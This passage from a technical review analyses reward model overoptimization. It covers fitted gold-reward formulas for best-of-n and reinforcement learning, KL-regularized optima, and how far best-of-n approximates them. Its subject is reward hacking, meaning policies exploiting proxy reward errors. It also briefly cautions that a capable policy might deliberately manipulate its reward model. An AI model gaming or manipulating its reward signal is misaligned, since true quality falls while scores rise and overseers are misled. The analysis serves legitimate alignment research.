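The estimator is least precise at the right-hand end of the curve. When $n = N$ there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer. Averaging over many prompts helps, and is necessary because results for single prompts are erratic. On the riddle, the winner for $n$ from 100 to 1,000 was an answer about tornadoes with a gold reward of −0.34, while the winner at $n = 30{,}000$, an answer about potholes, had the highest gold reward in the printed series, above the sponge answer's. Neighboring points on a curve also share most of their data, so their errors are correlated, and a smooth best-of-n curve is weak evidence that the estimates are precise.

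### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The reason for the square root is easiest to see for a small change. Multiply each response's probability by $1 + \varepsilon h(y)$, where $h$ says which responses gain and which lose, and averages zero under the base policy. Then

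$$\text{change in expected reward} = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[r\,h], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence, so the gain is proportional to $d$. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported a roughly linear relationship between the reward model's score and $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during training.

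Gold reward starts out rising with $d$ and then bends down. The fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which the literature also calls $\beta$. $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends. The penalty term grows in proportion to $d$ for best-of-n but only in proportion to $\log d$ for reinforcement learning.

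Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning slope is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At that distance $\alpha - \beta\log d = \beta$, so the height of the reinforcement learning peak is $\beta$ times its distance.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
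| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\dfrac{\alpha}{2\beta}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\dfrac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ where the gain is gone | $\dfrac{\alpha}{\beta}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

At the distance in the last row, gold reward has fallen back to the base policy's average. For best-of-n, this distance is always twice the peak distance in $d$, or four times in nats. For reinforcement learning, it is $e$ times the peak distance in $d$, or about 7.4 times in nats. These ratios don't depend on the coefficients, so relative to the peak distance, gold reward always declines more gently under the reinforcement-learning formula than under the best-of-n formula.

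This example uses made-up coefficients, chosen to give the two peaks nearly the same height. $\alpha$ is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is 0.25 for both.

| $d$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gold reward | RL gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | **1.00** | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | **1.01** |
| 6 | 36 | −3.00 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 64 | −8.00 | 0.64 |
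| 11 | 121 | −19.25 | 0.01 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws, and has lost its whole gain at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. The negative values beyond 16 nats are out of reach in practice, since 36 nats would require about $10^{16}$ answers to a single prompt. Nothing comparable stops a reinforcement learning run from continuing past its peak at 16.4 nats.

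The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted best-of-n maxima gives the maximum gold score as $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. The maximum score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. In the example, the peak is at distance 2 and the score there is 1. The conference version repeats the caption, so anyone who computes a peak from published coefficients should use the formula in the table. The error may well be confined to the caption.

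### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the new points followed the curve. The formula could have failed this test, although the extrapolation was modest because $d$, the variable in the formula, rose only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, while $n$ rose sixtyfold.

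The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. According to the conference version, the researchers chose its form after seeing all the data. They then fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the low-KL part of each curve and checked the extrapolation against the rest. This tests the coefficients, but it doesn't independently test the form, which was chosen using the same data. The formula has still proved useful elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward, the paper reports that the formula has half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL.

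The formula must also be wrong near the origin. As $d$ shrinks toward zero, $-\log d$ grows without limit, so the curve starts with infinite slope. No policy can achieve this, because the small-change argument above limits the gain per unit of $d$ to $\sqrt 2$ standard deviations of the reward, or about 1.41 on the normalized gold scale. For the made-up coefficients, the formula breaks this limit only when $d$ is below 0.04, which is a KL divergence of less than two thousandths of a nat. This flaw matters when looking for a theory behind the formula, but it hardly affects the peak read off a fitted curve.

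Gao and colleagues looked for a replacement with a finite slope at the origin. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ gives a slope of $\alpha$ there, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. Its best fits had a small $\gamma$, which made them close to the logarithmic formula, because $(d^{\gamma}-1)/\gamma$ approaches $\log d$ as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

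The power law is exactly the best-of-n formula when $\gamma = 1$ and practically the reinforcement learning formula when $\gamma$ is near zero, so a single exponent could describe the difference in shape between the two curves. But the team found these formulas by trial and did not derive them, so the exponent does not explain why the curves differ.

Oddly, the proxy reward was harder to model than the gold reward. The researchers could fit the same formulas to proxy scores, with a much smaller $\beta$ for best-of-n, but the fits systematically underestimated the scores when extrapolated to higher KL. A straight line in $d$ also failed for best-of-n, because the real curve looks straight but is slightly concave.

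A straight line in $d$ is a natural guess for the proxy score under best-of-$n$, because if a prompt's proxy scores followed a bell curve, the expected best of $n$ would be between 1.28 and 1.35 standard deviations per unit of $d$ for every $n$ from 2 to 60,000. The measured bend suggests that very high proxy scores are somewhat rarer than in a bell curve. Whatever the cause, the formulas cannot reliably forecast the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because they predict only the gold score well.

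### What changes the coefficients

The team varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ worked for all sizes and only $\beta$ needed to vary. For both methods, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so gold reward kept rising for longer with larger proxies. These trends can be used to predict the peak for proxy sizes that nobody has trained yet.

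A small change in $\beta$ has very different consequences in the two formulas. Lower it from 0.25 to 0.20 in the made-up example:

| | Peak, $\beta = 0.25$ | Peak, $\beta = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.00 at 4.0 nats | 1.25 at 6.3 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.01 at 16.4 nats | 1.48 at 54.6 nats |

In the reinforcement-learning formula the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is in an exponent, so the peak moves out more than threefold. This also makes the predicted peak sensitive to errors in the coefficients. Someone who took $\beta$ to be 0.20 when it was really 0.25 would expect the peak at more than three times the right KL divergence and overestimate its height by almost half. The curve is quite flat near the top, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little true quality.

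Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than random guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Extra training on the same comparisons could not make up for the lack of data. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684 with no change in gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as those four passes, brought the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved gold reward.

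Beyond the threshold, larger proxies mostly improved faster with more data, but they needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to reach it. This contradicted other results the researchers had seen internally, and they suggested that it may be an artifact of the setup. They also guessed that two proxies with the same test loss would stand up to optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss, and found weak evidence for this in the best-of-1,000 scores. If this is right, developers could compare proxies by test loss, which is easy to measure, before optimizing anything against them.

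These experiments produced no clean law for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law for gold reward itself, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If so, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 12%.

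The effect of policy size is the least certain of the scaling results, because Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from better answers and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The result was similar with a 12-million-parameter proxy and with one of 3 billion. Over this fivefold range of policy sizes, the proxy mattered much more than the policy for where the decline began. Whether this extends to far more capable models is an open question, and they caution that their laws may break down once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

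### The two methods at the same KL divergence

Gao and colleagues had to plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on different horizontal scales because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement in gold reward and before gold reward starts to fall.

A KL budget that is safe for one method can therefore be wrong for the other. In the made-up example, a limit of 16 nats stops reinforcement learning almost exactly at its best point but allows best-of-n to continue until it has lost all its gains in true quality. The two methods' curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL.

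## Whether the two methods aim at the same distribution

If best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced the same distribution of answers, that would explain why their curves against proxy reward look alike. Best-of-n has a known distribution, the base policy reweighted by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the quantile of an answer's proxy reward under the base policy. PPO's distribution depends on learning rates, batch sizes and when training stops, so theorists instead study the policy that a perfect optimizer would reach.

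### The exact solution of KL-regularized RL

Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. KL-regularized RL looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. The *tilted distribution*, or tilt, multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its scaled reward:

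$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. With this expression in place of $r$ in the objective, the base policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals the tilt, so the tilt is the only optimal policy. Tomihari and Sato (2026) give a recent version of this standard rewriting in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. The rewriting also implies, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out, that a policy's shortfall on the objective is exactly the penalty weight times its KL divergence from the tilt.

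Suppose the answers A, B and C from the earlier example score 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score | KL from base | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Tilt | 0.165 | 0.225 | 0.610 | 1.445 | 0.338 | 1.108 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 1.386 | 0.614 |

Always giving C earns the top score but falls 0.494 short of the maximum objective value. This shortfall equals the policy's KL divergence from the tilt, $-\log 0.610$.

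Some developers set a KL budget instead of a penalty. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the policy with the highest expected reward within that budget is still a tilt, with its strength set so that the KL divergence equals the budget.

The derivation needs $Z$ to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it always is when there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper limit. When high scores are common enough to make $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$, no optimum exists. This is the heavy-tailed case in which Kwa and colleagues found that a KL penalty gives no protection. The 2026 paper also traces the formula to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

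### Best-of-n is a tilt for a different reward

The logarithm of the factor by which each method changes a response's probability is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\ \ \text{for the tilt} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (n-1)\log u(y)\ \ \text{for best-of-n}.$$

The two expressions match when $\log u$ replaces the reward and $1/(n-1)$ replaces $\beta$. The best-of-64 distribution is therefore the exact solution of a KL-regularized RL problem whose reward is the logarithm of the proxy quantile and whose penalty weight is 1/63. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this identity to train models to imitate best-of-n. For base policies that can generate the same response more than once, it adds to the reward a correction between 0 and $\log n/(n-1)$, which is 0.066 at $n = 64$.

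So both methods solve the same kind of problem, with different rewards. The table compares the log-quantile with the raw score of the same answers when scores follow a bell curve:

| Proxy quantile $u$ | $\log u$ | Raw score (standard deviations from the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.33 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.28 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 2.33 |
| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 3.72 |

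The log-quantile falls steeply among bad answers and hardly changes among good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it is harder to exploit than a raw reward because it discourages bad answers more than it encourages exceptional ones. That seems right for small $n$, but the penalty weight shrinks as $n$ grows, which magnifies even tiny differences near the top. Best-of-1,000 multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile 0.9999 by a factor about 20,000 times as large as for one at 0.99. At every $n$, though, no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely.

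Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when rewards are continuous and distinct, the raw reward itself gives the same distribution if and only if it is a linear function of the log-quantile, $r = b + s\log u$ with $s$ positive. The top score is then $b$, and the base policy's answers fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount with average $s$. The tilt's weight is proportional to $u^{s/\beta}$, which is the weight for best-of-n with $n = 1 + s/\beta$. For such a reward, every best-of-n policy is also a tilt, and changing $n$ is equivalent to changing the penalty.

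Real text is discrete, so the match can't be perfect, but the error is small. With $d$ equally likely answers and the same reward, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find a divergence between the two policies of about $\frac{n}{8(n-2)d^2}$ nats. For best-of-10 over 100 answers, that is less than 0.00002 nats.

But a reward of this shape is odd because it makes near-perfect answers the most common kind and leaves a long tail of terrible ones. A bell curve is a better first guess for a reward model's scores, and it gives a different result.

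### When the scores follow a bell curve

Let the base policy's scores on a prompt have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their density is proportional to $e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}$. Multiplying it by $e^{s/\beta}$ and completing the square gives another bell curve with the same width, centered at $\sigma^2/\beta$. Two bell curves of equal width whose centers lie $t$ standard deviations apart have a KL divergence of $t^2/2$. Here $t = \sigma/\beta$, so the tilt's gain in expected score is

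$$\sigma t = \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The gain from best-of-n is the average maximum of $n$ draws from the bell curve. With $\sigma = 1$ and both methods at the KL divergence of best-of-n:

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Tilt's gain | Best-of-n's gain | Share | KL of best-of-n from the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.564 | 91% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.128 | 1.029 | 91% | 0.11 |
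| 64 | 3.175 | 2.520 | 2.344 | 93% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.438 | 3.241 | 94% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 10.002 | 4.473 | 4.270 | 95% | 0.91 |

Best-of-n gets over 90% of the possible gain throughout, and its share slowly rises, so the two methods' average scores converge in relative terms. The last column also rises, which shows that the two distributions move further apart. The scores of best-of-1,000 winners cluster together, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, while the tilt's scores remain as spread out as the base policy's.

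The spread matters most at the extremes. Under the tilt in the row for $n = 1{,}000$, about 5.9% of answers score more than five standard deviations above the base policy's mean. Under best-of-1,000, only about 0.03% do, because the base policy produces such answers only three times in ten million and best-of-n can multiply that rate by at most 1,000. The reward model's training data probably contained no answers like these. Two policies can therefore have the same KL divergence and nearly the same expected score, while one produces answers in the range where the reward model is least tested 200 times as often.

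### A ceiling for every policy

The bell-curve result also sets a limit for rewards that are not bell-shaped. Since the second term of the rewritten objective is never positive, every policy satisfies $J(\pi) \le \beta\log Z$. Call a reward *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if its tails under the base policy are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, which in exact terms means

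$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r])}\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2 \quad\text{for every } \lambda.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \;\le\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The left side does not involve $\beta$, so the inequality holds for whichever $\beta$ makes the right side smallest. That value is $\sigma/\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and it leaves

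$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Mroueh states this bound for both best-of-n and the RL optimum. The bound explains why researchers kept finding that the proxy score rose roughly with the square root of KL, and it implies that no algorithm can beat that rate while the base policy's scores have such tails. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tilt reaches the bound exactly. If their tails are somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence, so the proxy score can rise faster.

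The derivation does not assume that $r$ is the reward being optimized, so the same ceiling applies to gold reward, with $\sigma$ measured on the gold scale. Gold reward can be anywhere below that ceiling, including below the base policy's average.

### Closeness for very long answers

Yang and colleagues set out to explain why best-of-n does so well on plots of reward against KL, and their result is the one that others usually cite for the two methods being equivalent. Its premises are strong:

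- The base policy draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, with no memory of what came before.
- The reward of an answer is the sum of rewards for its tokens.
- The number of draws is $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the KL budget, and the budget grows in proportion to the answer's length $m$.

They then show that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt, divided by $m$, goes to zero as answers get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the least realistic assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that is a sum over neighboring contexts. They also find that the KL divergence per token goes to zero.

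The abstract of the 2024 paper goes further and concludes that the two distributions "must be close in KL divergence". The theorem supports this only for the divergence divided by length, and the total divergence should grow. Under the tilt, the total score of $m$ independent tokens varies by an amount proportional to $\sqrt m$, while the score of the best of exponentially many draws varies by a roughly constant amount. This mismatch in spread adds about $\frac12\log m$ nats to the divergence, which vanishes for large $m$ only if it is divided by $m$. The last column of the bell-curve table shows the same effect.

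The required number of draws is also far too large to be practical. A budget of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens needs $e^{20}$ draws, about half a billion. At practical $n$, closeness per token is weak evidence that two policies behave alike. Best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from the *base policy*, or 0.006 nats per token for a 500-token answer, yet it still changes the answers.

Even in the memoryless model, tilting the policy keeps tokens independent, while best-of-n makes them depend on each other. Yang and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens, answers two tokens long, and $n = 2$. The highest-scoring answer repeats one token, and best-of-2 returns it 7.8% of the time. In the answers best-of-2 returns, that token appears in each position with probability 0.334, so if the tokens were independent, the highest-scoring answer would appear 11.2% of the time.

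Their numerical checks are stronger evidence. They drew a random base distribution $p$ and a random distribution $q$ whose logarithm served as the reward. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilt for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the gap was below 0.5 nats. They call the first result striking, but it may depend on how they generated the random numbers. If they used the simple method of drawing numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescaling them to sum to one, the reward is the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant. This is almost exactly the log-quantile, the special case in which the two methods coincide. Bell-shaped rewards would have given a gap near 0.67 nats at $n = 1{,}000$.

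### Bounds at finite n

For a real system the useful guarantee would be one that holds at a given $n$. Mroueh offers one for rewards between $-M$ and $M$. With $n = e^{\Delta}$, and with $\lambda$ as the penalty weight that makes the tilt spend exactly $\Delta$ nats, the bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,M\,(e^{2M/\lambda}-1)}{\lambda}\;e^{-\Delta/2}.$$

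The right side does not converge to zero as $n$ grows, even though its last factor equals $1/\sqrt n$, because $\lambda$ has to shrink as the budget grows. The tilt raises a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2M/\lambda}$, so its KL divergence is at most $2M/\lambda$, and hence $2M/\lambda$ is at least $\Delta$. The right side is therefore at least $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\Delta\sinh(\Delta/2)$, which increases with $n$ and is already 41 nats at $n = 64$. For a reward spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bound at $n = 64$ is around $10^{77}$ nats, while the true divergence is 0.69. The inequality is correct but gives no evidence that the two policies are close.

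*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a much better guarantee for a modified method, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$ instead of always taking the top-scoring one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilt from this policy is at most $\frac1n\sinh^2\!\big(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and 1,000 draws, that is 0.013 nats. As $\lambda \to 0$, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n and the bound goes to infinity. More draws bring the soft version closer to one fixed tilt, but in ordinary best-of-n the target moves further toward the top score as $n$ grows.

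The paper also has a small example in which ordinary best-of-n stays well away from the optimum until $n$ is about 50. There are three possible outputs with very unequal gaps between their scores. Here are the probabilities for best-of-4 and for the tilt with the same KL divergence, 0.425 nats:

| Score | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 75% | 31.6% | 46.6% |
| 0.164 | 20% | 49.8% | 19.3% |
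| 0.820 | 5% | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| **Average score** | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |

Best-of-4 gets only about two thirds of the tilt's gain. Most of the probability it moves goes to the middle output, which ranks above the worst one but scores hardly better. The tilt barely changes the middle output's probability and moves probability to the top output, which scores much higher.

### Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

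The three-output example counts against best-of-n only if the sizes of the reward gaps are meaningful. Gui and colleagues argue that they often aren't, because the reward model is trained only on which of two answers people preferred. They replace expected reward with the win rate against the base policy, which depends only on ranks, and look for the policy with the highest win rate at each KL divergence.

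On a single prompt, the win rate of a policy is the average proxy quantile of its answers. Maximizing win rate under a KL penalty is therefore KL-regularized RL with the reward $u$, and the solution is a tilt with weight proportional to $e^{cu}$ for some positive $c$. Its win rate and KL divergence are

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c\,(e^c-1)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{e^c-1} - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

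Best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, while the highest possible win rate at the same KL divergence is 67.6%. This is the largest gap for any $n$. Best-of-4 gets 80.0% against a maximum of 80.4%, and for best-of-64 the gap is less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The distributions themselves converge in this comparison, unlike in the one with bell-curve scores. Best-of-n is the tilt for $\log u$, by the log-quantile identity, and the optimum is the tilt for $u$. Near the top of the ranking, $\log u$ is almost equal to $u - 1$, and subtracting a constant from a reward does not change its tilt. As $n$ grows, nearly all of the winner's probability lies in this region.

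Gui and colleagues' theorem uses the same reward to select answers and to evaluate them. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) select answers with a proxy and evaluate them with the true reward, which the proxy only approximates. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, measuring success by expected true reward and the proxy's error by squared differences in score. Sriraman and Block object that rescaling the proxy changes its squared error but not which answer wins, and they doubt that a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence is comparisons. They measure success by true win rate, and the proxy's error by how often it ranks pairs of base-policy answers differently from the true reward. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen $n$, but it still exploits the proxy's mistakes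 when $n$ is too large.

This is partly a dispute about whether the gaps between scores are meaningful. The Bradley–Terry formula gives them meaning by converting them into probabilities of being preferred. A method that ignores the gaps loses information if the fitted gaps are accurate, but is safer if they are artifacts of the fit.

### How each method divides its KL among prompts

The two methods differ more across prompts than on a single prompt. Best-of-n produces about the same KL divergence on every prompt, as long as answers seldom repeat, because the divergence then depends only on $n$. The tilt applies the same penalty weight $\beta$ to every prompt, so its divergence is larger where scores vary more. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt's divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats.

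Take two prompts, one where the base policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and one where it is 1.5. Compare best-of-4 with a single tilt ($\beta \approx 0.99$) that has the same average KL:

| | Best-of-4: KL | Best-of-4: gain | Tilt: KL | Tilt: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prompt ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Wide prompt ($\sigma = 1.5$) | 0.64 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 2.27 |
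| **Average** | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.26 |

The tilt does worse than best-of-4 on the narrow prompt and much better on the wide one. If it had to use 0.64 nats of KL on each prompt, its average gain would be 1.13. So a little more than half of its 0.23 lead over best-of-4 comes from how it divides the KL between the prompts, and the rest comes from the shape of the distribution. Yang and colleagues' setup cannot show the first effect because it sets the same KL limit for every prompt.

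Whether this division helps depends on why the scores are widely spread. Answers to some prompts differ more in quality, but for other prompts the reward model may just give more extreme scores. The tilt is then strongest on prompts where the proxy is no more reliable than elsewhere.

### Pass or fail

Some rewards take only two values, such as whether a piece of code passes or fails its tests. Suppose an answer passes with probability $p$ under the base policy. Best-of-n then passes with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, while the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. Neither method distinguishes between answers with the same reward, so each only moves probability from failing answers to passing ones. On a single prompt, every best-of-n policy is therefore exactly a tilt with some penalty weight. The conflict between win rate and expected reward also disappears, because both are linear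 functions of the pass rate.

The required penalty weight depends on the prompt, however. On a prompt where the base policy passes half the time, best-of-4 multiplies the odds by 15. The last column applies that same factor everywhere, as a single RL penalty would:

| Base pass rate | Best-of-4 pass rate | Factor on the odds | Tilt with factor 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4% | 4.7 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 15 | 93.8% |
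| 90% | 99.99% | 1,111 | 99.3% |

On the hard prompt, the tilt's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.82 nats, and best-of-4's is 0.22. On the easy prompt, best-of-4 removes nearly every failure, while about seven responses in a thousand still fail under the tilt. Two systems with identical policies on the middle prompt would score quite differently on a benchmark of hard problems.

### The same mix at every score

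Both methods change a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score for that prompt. Gui and colleagues place them in one class for this reason, with policies of the form

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto f_x\big(r(x,y)\big)\,\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $f_x$ never decreases. For the tilt $f_x$ is an exponential, and for best-of-n it is a power of the quantile. Two responses with equal scores get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the base policy. (Best-of-n with tied scores needs random tie-breaking for this.) If 30% of the base policy's answers at some score contain an invented citation, then 30% of the optimized policy's answers at that score will contain one too, however small the penalty or large the $n$.

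Let $g_x(s)$ be the average gold reward of the base policy's answers to prompt $x$ with proxy score $s$. For any policy in the class, the expected gold reward on that prompt is the average of $g_x(s)$ over the scores the policy produces. Best-of-n and the tilt therefore average the same function and differ only in how often they produce each score. Two such policies with the same distribution of scores on every prompt have the same expected gold reward, even though one reranks finished answers and the other is the ideal endpoint of training. If $g_x$ falls at high scores, enough optimization of either kind will lower the expected gold reward.

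A policy outside the class pays for the difference in KL. The divergence from the base policy splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\text{ between the score distributions}}_{\text{moves the proxy reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\text{ within each score}}_{\text{changes the mix}}.$$

The second part is zero for best-of-n and the tilt, but it may not be zero for a trained network, because the network's updates can favor one style among equally scored answers.

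## Why trained policies spend more KL, and how to compare the methods fairly

The tilt has the highest possible expected proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so best-of-n can at most match it. PPO optimizes the same reward but has achieved less of it than best-of-n at the same KL. In the 2020 summarization project, the PPO policy was farther from the base policy than best-of-n was at equal proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues found reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n. PPO therefore did not reach the tilt in those runs. Correcting the best-of-n formula for repeated answers would widen the gap.

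Any policy falls short of the tilt on the KL-regularized objective by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the tilt. When the policy and the tilt have the same KL divergence from the base policy, the whole shortfall is in reward, so the missing reward measures how far the policy is from the tilt. If a prompt's scores follow a bell curve, best-of-64 gains 2.34 standard deviations with a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base policy, and the minimum for that gain is 2.75. If a trained policy had the same gain at 10 nats, more than 7 of those nats would come from changes that did not raise its average score.

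The extra KL in trained policies comes from the training, since sampling can nearly reach the optimum. *Best-of-Poisson*, a method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws a random number of answers and returns the best. When the reward is the proxy quantile, it uses at most 0.007 nats more KL than the tilt.

### Where the extra nats go

The simplest way to waste KL is to change something that doesn't affect the proxy reward. Suppose an answer has ten places where the base policy is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, such as "for example" and "for instance", and the proxy scores both the same. If a trained policy always uses the same phrasing at each place, its KL from the base policy is $10\log 2 \approx 6.9$ nats, with no gain in reward. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of only 5.9 nats, and best-of-n would need about 2,780 draws to reach 6.9. Long answers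 contain far more than ten such choices, and shifting a hundred of them from 50–50 to 75–25 adds 13 nats.

Training can produce such habits by accident. If the better answers in an early batch happen to contain "for instance", the update makes that phrase more likely, and nothing in the reward later makes it less likely. A KL penalty would, but Gao and colleagues used none in their main runs.

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the top-scoring answer, so a useful policy has to come from stopping training early. Stopping early doesn't have to waste KL. Suppose an ideal trainer changes each answer's log-probability at a rate equal to the answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. After time $t$, its policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{tr}$, the tilt with $\beta = 1/t$, so whenever training stops, the policy has the highest average reward possible for its KL.

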